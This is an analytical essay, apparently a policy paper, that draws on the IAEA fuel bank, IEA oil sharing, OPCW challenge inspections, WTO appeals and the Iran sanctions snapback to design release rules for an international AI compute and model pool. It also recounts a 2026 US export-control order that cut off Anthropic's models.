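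In December 2010 the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 to 0, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent. Opposition had softened less than it might appear from the vote. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows how each country voted, and none of the eight earlier opponents voted yes. Four abstained, Pakistan stayed away, and the other three had left the Board. However, India and Kenya moved from abstaining to supporting. American diplomats had lobbied hard, and the plan specified that a country could receive fuel without giving up its right to enrich uranium.

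According to Harvey, the sceptics also made sure that the bank's criteria would include no safeguards requirement beyond the agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already requires. A state does not have to accept the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. This made supply more certain, since every extra condition is another possible ground for refusal.

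Powerful suppliers risked little by accepting automatic release on this scale. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the fuel bank project at the IAEA until 2012, notes that the bank holds enough uranium for three refuellings, while the market provides more than 380 each year. The bank therefore holds less than 1% of a year's supply, and the suppliers kept control of the rest. The fuel bank and the IMF's reserve tranche both suggest that large states will accept release without a vote when the amount is small, but a leading AI model would be a much larger concession.

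### Can one member put supply on hold?

The fourth criterion lets the Board intervene in individual cases again. Under the Board's rules, any IAEA member, even one without a seat on the Board, can put an item on the provisional agenda by submitting a request with an explanatory memorandum. It needs no supporters. A state on the Board can also call a meeting, normally with at least 72 hours' notice, rather than wait for the next regular one. One hostile government can therefore put an applicant's safeguards record on the provisional agenda within days.

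Whether that would stop the fuel depends on what "under consideration" means, and the published criteria do not define it. If an issue is under consideration as soon as it appears on the provisional agenda, a single state can suspend the applicant's eligibility. If it is under consideration only after the Board adopts the agenda, the accusing state needs the other governors to agree. The Director General would have to choose between these readings, probably under pressure from both sides.

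Harvey thinks the criterion is reasonably objective because a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation. The rules do let a simple majority delete an agenda item, but the applicant would then have to win a vote, and the procedure exists so that it doesn't have to. A tie would leave the item in place. If 12 governors stayed away, the Board would lack a quorum and could not delete the item. The applicant's one advantage would be that abstentions do not count, so it could win by ten votes to nine if the other governors preferred not to take sides.

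An earlier draft gave a lone accuser less power. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes it as excluding a state only if the Board was considering a "specific report" on that state's safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, has a similar test for transfers of enrichment technology. Its guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), refer to a report by the IAEA's staff (its secretariat) that identifies a breach. Under that test, a hostile government cannot exclude a state until the staff have reported a breach in writing.

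Goldschmidt, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, thought the draft too lenient. Under it, a state could still qualify for fuel if inspectors found undeclared nuclear material but mentioned it only in their annual report. The final wording, "issues", can cover such a case, but it also makes a false accusation more likely to block supply. An AI pool could avoid some of this trade-off by accepting only written findings from its own inspectors, including unresolved suspicions. Each finding could lapse after 60 days unless the council confirmed it.

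No state is known to have used the agenda to block an application. The criterion has excluded at least one country, but on more solid grounds. Harvey wrote in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (2010) that Iran could not use the Russian reserve because the Board had recognised several safeguards violations in Iran.

### Judging why supply failed

The Director General also has to decide whether the applicant's supply has failed and why. The 2009 draft limited the bank to disruptions without a technical or commercial cause, and Goldschmidt doubted that the Director General could identify them. The IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts, which usually send disputes to three arbitrators who may take months or years. If a supplier stops deliveries and blames unpaid bills, the customer may blame a quarrel over foreign policy. Both may be right, and the reactor will need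 fuel long before the arbitrators decide.

Later documents made claims easier to support. Yudin reports that, for the Russian reserve, the IAEA would consider a claim if there was prima facie evidence for it and no clear information against it. The published criteria for the bank in Kazakhstan mention only "exceptional circumstances". But when the IAEA signed the host agreement in 2015, its Director General, Yukiya Amano, described the bank as a remedy for a "non-commercial disruption", so a supplier could still argue that a dispute over money did not qualify.

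A low standard of proof suits fuel because a mistake has minor consequences. The recipient pays the full price, inspectors monitor the material, and the IAEA can restock. Nobody can reliably recall a copy of model weights, so members of an AI pool would probably want stronger evidence. Gathering it would take time that the applicant might not have.

The second criterion, that a state must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere, leaves a similar gap. The criteria do not specify how many sellers the state must approach or whether an offer at three times the usual price counts as available supply. An AI pool could avoid this gap by setting numerical thresholds, for example by treating a service as unavailable if it has been down for 48 hours and two other providers have refused to replace it.

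The Director General is not fully independent of the Board either. The rules place the office under the Board's authority and control, and 12 governors can block an appointment if all 35 vote. A Director General who wants another term therefore has reason to avoid angering a large group of states.

The Board might also change the criteria. Its rules require a two-thirds majority to reopen a decision within four months, but a simple majority appears to be enough after that. Opponents of a delivery could therefore propose a stricter condition instead of objecting to the applicant by name. The Russian reserve is better protected against this because its main conditions are in a treaty with Russia, which the Board cannot rewrite alone. An AI pool could get similar protection by putting its release criteria in its charter and requiring a large majority to amend them.

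### Uranium with conditions attached

States that export uranium often attach conditions, known in the trade as "flags", that follow the material to later owners, including a right to approve further transfers. Rauf recounts that some supplier states wanted the IAEA to respect their flags and get their consent before passing the uranium on. Each supplier would then have had a veto over whatever it had sold to the bank.

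The secretariat refused because the bank could not credibly promise fuel that a supplier might withhold. A government that had cut off a customer could have cut it off again when it turned to the IAEA. The agency therefore planned to buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. It pointed out that Russia had already authorised it to transfer Russian-owned uranium from Angarsk to any state that met the agreed criteria.

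Read on its own, one clause of the model supply agreement could seem to restore national conditions on supply, because it makes the fuel subject to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Rauf argues that the clause refers to the IAEA's Statute and the Board's criteria, not to national export controls. He cites a 2012 internal secretariat note concluding that the uranium would be available to any eligible state. Rauf knows the project well, but an internal note does not bind a supplier, and a government could insist on its own reading just as a shipment was due to leave. The purchase contracts matter more, because a seller that has given up its right of consent in a contract can hardly invoke it later.

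Recipients need the IAEA's consent to enrich the fuel further, reprocess it, send it to another country or move it away from the power plant. An AI pool could similarly forbid members to pass on model weights while giving the original developer no say over who receives them. The developer's government would also have to give up any such say, because it could otherwise use export controls to block transfers.

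### The way out of Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is landlocked and usually sends its nuclear exports several thousand kilometres by rail to the Russian port of St Petersburg. Rauf reported in 2015 that the IAEA seemed to be considering another route, to Shanghai. That June, the agency and Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, signed an agreement that lets the bank's uranium cross Russia free of interference, restrictions and taxes. In 2018 the IAEA signed a transit contract with the Russian company Tenex, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

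Fuel from Angarsk also leaves through St Petersburg, so a state in conflict with Russia might lose access to both reserves at once. Stopping a train would break Russia's commitment, but the state would still have no fuel. Members of an AI pool could face the same problem if two data centres in different countries relied on one cable or one cloud company.

The host agreement limits what Kazakhstan can do. The IAEA's property is immune from seizure and exempt from export bans, and three arbitrators settle any dispute that negotiation does not. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice. The deadline for notice passed in January 2026 with no public sign that either side gave it, so the agreement will probably continue until January 2037. The Times of Central Asia reported in 2026 that the bank was still at Ulba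 under IAEA ownership, and that Kazakhstan and the agency had a cooperation plan running to 2036. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the IAEA Reaffirm Commitment to Further Strengthening Multifaceted Cooperation* reports that the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, praised the bank's successful operation. There is also no public sign that Russia has withdrawn from the transit agreement, though it has not yet been tested by a delivery to a customer.

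### Paying for fuel and making it usable

A state also needs money to buy the uranium and a factory to make it into fuel. Rauf estimated that the uranium, cylinders and delivery for the whole bank would cost at least $130 million. A state that needed all of it might have to find a similar sum before the cylinders left Ulba, possibly during the crisis that had interrupted its supply. The bank offers a right to buy, which is of little use to a government that cannot pay. A compute pool could avoid this problem by collecting contributions in advance and treating emergency machine time as already paid for.

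The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, which reactors cannot use as fuel. A plant must first convert it into uranium dioxide, and a fabricator must then press that into pellets and build fuel assemblies to fit the particular reactor. Harvey notes that the Russian proposal did not specify who would do this work. He suggests extending the guarantees to fabrication, perhaps through a 2006 Japanese plan under which the IAEA would match states in need with spare capacity elsewhere. Without such a guarantee, a state whose only suitable fabricator is in the country that cut it off would receive uranium it could not use. Similarly, a state that received model weights could not use them without enough compute to run them.

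John Ritch, who then led the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, raised a broader objection in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. He said nobody had explained how governments would deny fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments and then supply that country through the IAEA. The bank's design partly resolves this problem, since the IAEA already owns the uranium and those governments have no vote on its release. The objection still applies to transport and fabrication, where the applicant may need help from a government that has just refused it fuel.

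### Reserves under one state's control

NTI's *Sam Nunn Lauds Kazakhstan’s Commitment to Nonproliferation at LEU Bank Signing Ceremony* describes the bank in Kazakhstan as the first international fuel bank outside the control of any one country. The United States and Russia each keep a reserve on their own territory, but the two reserves differ in who decides whether to release fuel.

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | American reserve |
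|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the stored uranium | IAEA | Russia | United States |
| Who decides on release | Director General | Director General | US government |
| Export permission | exempt from Kazakh export bans | Russia must issue the licences | US government decides |

Russia pays for storage at Angarsk and owns the uranium until delivery. The IAEA valued the reserve at about $250 million in 2010. When the Director General sends a request, Russia must deliver the fuel to St Petersburg and issue every licence its law requires. Harvey reports that Russia's ambassador to the IAEA promised, "No one can interfere with this process." But the agreement provides only for consultations if the two sides disagree, and either side can end the agreement on one year's notice. The notice period would protect a state already waiting for a delivery, but not one that had given up its own enrichment plans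 and meant to rely on the reserve for decades.

The American Assured Fuel Supply began in August 2011. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Will the nuclear fuel bank open for business?*, the United States diluted 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to support it. Washington decides on each release, so the reserve can help an American ally that another supplier has cut off, but it offers little protection to a state in a dispute with the United States. A dominant AI state might prefer this kind of reserve because it could reward its friends without committing to supply anyone else.

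No state is publicly known to have drawn on any of the three reserves. Their founders expected them to be needed rarely, and the commercial market has generally worked, so the lack of use does not mean they have failed. But as a result, no Director General has yet had to approve a release against the wishes of a powerful government.

The United Kingdom proposed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, a guarantee that needs no stockpile, and the Board approved it in March 2011. Under this guarantee, a supplier state promises not to interrupt enrichment services for a particular customer. If the Director General certifies that the customer meets criteria much like the bank's, the supplier must grant the export licences. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise, but such a supplier would find it hard to deny political motives.

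This model would let the dominant state in an AI pool keep its chips and weights at home while giving up its discretion over licences. But under the draft agreement, according to the IAEA, the customer must comply with the supplier's published export licensing standards as well as its international obligations. A government that wanted to refuse could therefore try to publish stricter standards first. An AI pool that used such promises would need to fix the licensing standards on the day each member joined.

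## Rules under which supply goes ahead unless members vote to stop it

A reversed vote lets a delivery go ahead unless a set majority stops it. This is a smaller concession than the IAEA's Board made when it gave up its vote on individual releases of fuel.

### What reversal does to the arithmetic

Under an ordinary rule, supply needs a share q of the votes to go ahead, so a group with more than 1 − q of the votes can refuse it. If the same threshold applies to a vote to stop supply, the group needs at least q. Switching to this rule therefore raises the share of votes needed to refuse supply by 2q − 1, which is 2 percentage points at a threshold of 51%, 34 at 67% and 70 at 85%. At a bare majority, the switch changes little except the effect of ties and absences.

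In the six-member pool, A has 40% of the votes, B 20%, C 15%, D and E 10% each, and F 5%. The table compares the two rules at a 67% threshold.

| | Vote to supply | Vote to stop supply |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to refuse | more than 33% | at least 67% |
| Can A refuse alone? | yes | no, it needs at least two partners |
| Can the others refuse without A? | yes, B and C are enough | no, they have only 60% |
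| An absent member in effect helps | those against supply | those in favour |

The others can therefore cut off A only if the pool excludes the votes of the member concerned and applies the threshold to the rest. They would then need 67% of the remaining 60%, or about 40% of all votes, and B, C and D together have 45%.

### Oil sharing at the International Energy Agency

Oil-importing industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, in 1974. During the oil crisis of the previous winter, a joint response through the OECD, the industrial countries' economic organisation, would have needed every member's agreement. According to the IEA's official history, the founders therefore treated the first decision as a technical matter and left it to the agency's secretariat.

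Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the founding treaty as amended in 2022, sets out the procedure. The secretariat makes a finding when the group's oil supply has fallen, or is likely to fall, by at least 7% of its normal consumption. A committee of governments reviews the data, and then the Governing Board meets. Unless the Board votes within 48 hours not to act, members must reduce their consumption and share the available oil by formula. The whole process takes at most 24 days.

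Each country has three general votes, plus extra votes based on how much oil it consumes. The treaty lists 30 countries (the agency now has 32 members) with 190 votes in total, 45 of them held by the United States. To stop sharing across the group, opponents need 60% of all votes, or 114, and at least 68 of the 90 general votes, which takes 23 countries. The United States therefore cannot stop it alone. Any eight countries can keep it going by not voting to stop it.

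Sharing is harder to stop when a single country loses more than 7% of its normal consumption. Opponents then need 81 general votes, or 27 countries, and the votes for oil consumption do not count, so the country in trouble needs only three others on its side. If the Board stops sharing, it can later reverse that decision by an ordinary majority, which is easier to reach.

No country has ever received oil through this system. The only formal request in the official history came from Sweden in May 1979, when its shortfall exceeded 7% after the Iranian revolution had reduced exports. But sharing goes ahead unless members vote to stop it only if the secretariat has made a finding. Sweden was using the treaty's procedure for cases without a finding, which requires a majority to vote for sharing. The Board found too little support and sent the case back to the secretariat, which attributed the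 shortage to a hard winter, technical problems with Soviet deliveries and price controls, among other causes. Oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased.

A year later the agency's director told governments that the system did not cover shortages caused by strikes or normal market forces. This exclusion gave the secretariat more room for judgement, and it gave any state that wants to prevent sharing more to argue about.

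Members then put a political decision ahead of the automatic one. In 1984 they created a procedure for releasing emergency stocks together, under which governments consult and then agree on what each will do. In 1995 the Board decided that even when a shortage reached 7%, it would normally consider stock releases and cuts in consumption before sharing. It also told the secretariat to take such measures into account when reporting whether the threshold had been reached, which makes the secretariat less likely to find that it has been.

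The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six joint stock releases, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in March 2026. The last followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East, which cut the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz from about 20 million barrels a day to a trickle, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026). Governments met on 10 March, and the next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, each on a timetable suited to its own circumstances (IEA, 2026). By mid-October they had released about 330 million. The Board then promised to complete the remaining 100 million or so promptly, again "in line with national circumstances", according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

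Members may have left the sharing system unused because its trigger fits the oil market poorly. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* argues that a buyer who loses one source bids for oil from others, so a shortage spreads through higher prices and may never reach the 7% trigger anywhere. The United States, the largest member, also had little to gain from sharing. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, warned that in most disruptions the country would have to divert oil imports to other members.

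The 2026 release shows that members can agree unanimously within a day when they all face the same shortage. Oil released anywhere eases the world price, so the members did not have to choose who would receive it. If one member of an AI pool lost access alone, its position would be more like Sweden's, and it would be much harder to get the others to agree.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

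Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspections rather than supply go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the request is complete and begins preparations at once. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors.

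The Council has 41 members, and 31 must vote to stop an inspection. Ordinary questions of substance need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, so 14 members could block an inspection if it required approval under that rule. Letting inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them therefore more than doubles the number of states that a government trying to avoid one would have to win over.

Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may vote. If both have seats on the Council, 39 members remain, but opponents still need 31 votes to stop the inspection. Nine members can therefore ensure that it goes ahead by voting against the motion, abstaining or staying away. Excluding interested parties without lowering the required number of votes makes the default harder to overturn.

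No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The inspectors still prepare for one, and the director-general reported to the Council on their readiness in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The rule may have deterred violations, and governments may also have avoided using it for fear of finding nothing or provoking a request in return. Nobody yet knows whether a powerful state would let the inspectors in.

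After a failed vote, the host must give access to the site, but it may still protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate which rooms and records the team could see.

### Rulings and judges at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a reversed vote far more often. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Members now adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or there is a consensus against adoption. The winner can prevent that consensus by objecting, so it can secure adoption alone. Members have adopted hundreds of reports under this rule and have never rejected one.

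But appointing the judges who hear appeals still requires an ordinary consensus of members. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. Judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Successive American administrations complained that the judges exceeded their authority, treated earlier rulings as binding precedents and missed their 90-day deadline. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment.

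On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges on the WTO's Appellate Body ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The final judge left in November 2020. A proposal to start filling the seats eventually had the backing of 130 members, but by 2025 the United States had rejected it more than 80 times.

This gave losing governments a way to block rulings again, because members cannot adopt a report until any appeal is finished. In December 2022, Indonesia appealed a ruling it had lost to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The appeals body had no judges, so the ruling could not take effect. The United States had made such appeals possible for every member without having to block the adoption of any report.

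In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on a separate WTO article that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award binds both sides without a vote by the wider membership. Arbitrators issued the first award in December 2022, on Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and another in July 2025, in a patent dispute between the EU and China. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025.

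The substitute works only between governments that have accepted it, and the United States has not. As of the end of 2026, the original body has had no judges for six years, so a member that wins a panel ruling against the United States can still wait indefinitely for an appeal to be heard.

The reversed vote on rulings worked as its designers intended. The American refusals succeeded because each judge's term ended even if no successor had been appointed. A rule keeping judges in office until members replaced them would have removed most of a member's power to close the court, but it would also have let a member keep a judge it favoured by refusing to agree on a successor. An AI pool faces the same choice over the officials who certify that members qualify for supply.

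### The clause that restored sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a reversed vote to avoid a veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions even if Russia or China objected.

Under the resolution, any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. To pass that resolution, Iran's supporters would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, because the Council voted only on whether to keep them lifted.

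The veto now worked in the opposite direction. Any of the three Western permanent members could bring the sanctions back alone by giving notice and then vetoing the resolution to continue relief. If an AI pool required a new vote to continue supply after a complaint and let its dominant state veto it, that state could cut off any member in the same way. Supply therefore has to go ahead by default after a complaint as well as at the first delivery.

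The first attempt to use the clause failed in a dispute over whether the United States could still invoke it. The United States gave notice in August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the agreement, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but most governments ignored this.

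France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never withdrawn, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which far exceeded the agreed limit. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against, and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the arrangement for six months also received only four votes in favour. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

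So few members supported relief that it ended under the reversed voting rule without a Western veto. In an ordinary vote to restore the sanctions, the nine states that opposed relief would have been just enough to pass the resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Iran, Russia and China consider the restoration of sanctions invalid. They argue that the European governments had broken their promises of sanctions relief and had not properly completed the agreement's dispute procedure. In October 2025 they declared that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired on the original date. The Europeans reply that they began the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear. The resolution's wording favours them, since it requires only that a participant believe there has been a significant breach. It is less clear whether a state accused of breaking an agreement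 may still use its remedies, and no international court has decided that in this case.

The dispute matters because governments have to enforce the sanctions. The EU restored its own measures at the end of September 2025, while Russia declined to recognise the UN ones. The restored resolutions also rely on a committee of Council members that works by consensus, and on a panel of experts whose mandate needs regular renewal. Russia could obstruct both. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work.

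### The next step that needs consent

A reversed vote protects only the step it covers. States could prevent a result at the WTO or the IEA without winning the reversed vote, because an earlier or later step still needed agreement. At the WTO, that step was the appointment of judges. At the IEA, it was the secretariat's finding, and later the consultation that members added before that finding.

Founders of an AI pool would therefore need to decide what happens at every step between a request and a running service if nobody acts. If the staff have to certify an applicant, the charter can treat the certificate as issued after a fixed number of days without an answer. If the council has to pass a yearly budget, last year's can continue until it does. These defaults are easy to draft, but each one removes a chance for the dominant state to refuse, so it may accept only some of them.

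A rule that lets supply go ahead unless members vote to stop it cannot make a government act. The International Energy Agency's treaty obliges members to share oil, but a government still has to instruct its companies if they do not volunteer. Such a rule works best where the common body already holds the good or runs the machines, because it can then continue supply without anyone's help.

### Mistaken and dangerous deliveries

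The main objection to reversed votes is that a dangerous delivery goes ahead by default just as easily as a harmless one. Opponents who are right about an applicant may fail to gather enough votes in time, or their evidence may come from intelligence they cannot show the other members.

How serious this is depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the council fails to decide, and there is a probability p that the delivery is dangerous. A default of supply has an expected cost of pH, where H is the harm from a dangerous delivery. A default of refusal costs (1 − p)D, where D is the harm from denying a legitimate request. Supply is the better default when

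H/D < (1 − p)/p.

If one request in a hundred is dangerous, supplying is better than refusing as long as a dangerous delivery does less than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An extra week of machine time will often pass that test, since the pool can switch it off. The weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid may not pass, even if a much smaller share of requests is dangerous.

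The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members twelve hours to stop an inspection before it begins. That is enough time to reject an absurd request, but hardly enough for 31 governments to examine a difficult one. A pool could allow two weeks before the custodian releases model weights. For emergency machine time, it could start the service at once and let members vote while it runs.

The convention also limits the grounds for stopping an inspection. An AI pool could similarly require members who want to stop a delivery to state in writing which release condition the applicant failed. This would make it harder to refuse a rival on vague security grounds, and would give the applicant a specific claim to answer. With that protection against abuse, the pool could set a lower threshold for stopping deliveries, perhaps 60% instead of 67%, making real dangers easier to stop. In the six-member pool,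 A could then stop a delivery with the support of B or two of the others, rather than needing B and a third member. The requirement to give reasons is weaker when the evidence is secret, though an independent panel could examine it privately.

After an inspection, the OPCW's Council reviews whether the request was justified, and it can consider making a state that abused its right to request one pay. After a similar review, an AI pool could end a member's machine time, make it pay for damage or require a vote on its next request. But the pool could not retrieve a copy of the weights, so letting supply go ahead unless members vote to stop it is much safer for machine time than for weights.

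## Ways to block supply without a vote

A government without a veto in an AI pool can still use its own laws to stop supply if it licenses the developer, hosts the machines or pays much of the cost. The United States used such a law for its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and no international body had a vote on that order.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic began letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws, to repair code they maintained. On 2 June it extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

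A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of similar strength for the general public. Mythos 5, available only to approved users, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both new models, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. That evening the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

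Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would exploit the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

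Allies got no exemption. The British government lobbied for one, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, Foo and Bayer (2026) reported in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The Commission also had to take its case to the White House, because Anthropic could no longer grant access by itself. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company in Europe.

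On 26 June Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American institutions. The same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. There is no public record of an order to OpenAI, so a request may have been enough to limit the release.

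Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Foreign partners did not automatically regain access to Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic was still coordinating their access with Washington in July. ENISA began testing the model only in September.

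The allies had been using a commercial service, and no treaty promised them access. A charter would have given them grounds for a legal complaint, but the Commerce Department could still have written the letter.

### Export licences

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The department had often sent private letters of this kind about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

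It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still pending in June. The House vote suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power when it used it.

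Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. One possible reply is that users can train a rival model on those answers, but the essay finds this weak because the department's rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. Model weights are the technology itself, so the US government would have a stronger legal case for stopping an American developer from depositing them with a pool than it had for cutting off Fable's users.

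A weak legal case was enough to stop supply. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, when the models had been off for eleven days. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review, so a challenger must show a more serious fault, such as the department exceeding its powers. A pool member under cyberattack could win its case but get the model too late.

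American export law also covers American items abroad, so sending one from France to Brazil can require permission from Washington. It applies, too, to some foreign products made with American software or equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department used this rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. A pool in Geneva with chips from Taiwan could therefore depend on American licences to get replacements or to move machines from one member to another.

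A charter can reduce this dependence by requiring each supplier state to grant licences in advance, for the life of the agreement. The licences should name the common body as the recipient and cover spare parts, future models and onward transfers to members. Otherwise the supplier state could approve the first delivery and refuse the next. Advance licensing would also prevent the kind of supplier consent that the IAEA refused to accept for its uranium.

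American regulations let the Commerce Department suspend or revoke such an export licence without notice. The charter would therefore need an act of Congress that removed this discretion for the pool.

Supplier states would also want an exception for national security. The World Trade Organization's rules on goods let a government take certain measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify. The United States rejected the rulings, arguing that the WTO had no authority to judge its security. An AI pool could narrow its exception by listing the emergencies that qualify and ending each suspension of supply after 30 days unless the council extended it. A government might still ignore the deadline, but doing so would breach the charter.

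### The state that hosts the data centre

A host government can cut a data centre's power, seize its machines, refuse visas to its engineers or order it to serve national users first. It may also do nothing while a local court freezes the pool's property in a private lawsuit.

The usual protection is immunity, which Kazakhstan granted to the IAEA's property at the fuel bank. If the United States is the host, a pool should write its immunity into the treaty instead of relying on the general American statute on international organisations. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the statute gives these organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, so people can sue them over commercial activities, which could well include selling machine time. The statute also lets the president withdraw an organisation's immunity by executive order.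 The Court noted that an organisation's charter can give it wider protection.

Immunity also normally covers only the body's own property and staff. If the pool rented machines from an American cloud company, the US government could give the company orders, even if the machines were in another country. The pool would be safer if it owned its chips and employed the people who ran them.

Using several host states limits the damage that any one of them can do, but the pool then needs spare capacity. If it has n sites of equal size and must still meet all its members' needs after losing any one of them, the other n − 1 sites must be able to carry the full load. Total capacity therefore has to be n/(n − 1) times what members need. That means buying twice as many chips as members need with two sites, 33% more with four, and 11% more with ten.

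Spare capacity costs more when one state hosts a large share of the chips. If the dominant state hosts 40%, the remaining 60% must be able to serve everyone, so the total must be 1/0.6 times what members need, or 67% more. A charter that capped each country's share at 20% would reduce the extra to 25%. The dominant state may have the cheapest electricity and the most finished buildings, so members would have to weigh the cost of spare chips against the cost of building elsewhere.

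Storing a copy of the model weights in each country would be enough to keep them available if one host seized its copy. But each copy is another target for thieves, and a host that seized one could try to run the model itself. Separate sites also give little protection against a government that controls something they all need, such as replacement chips.

### Withheld money

Members can also stop paying. In October 2011 UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with the United States voting against. Two American statutes from the 1990s banned payments to any UN agency that took this step, so the United States stopped paying its dues, which made up 22% of UNESCO's regular budget.

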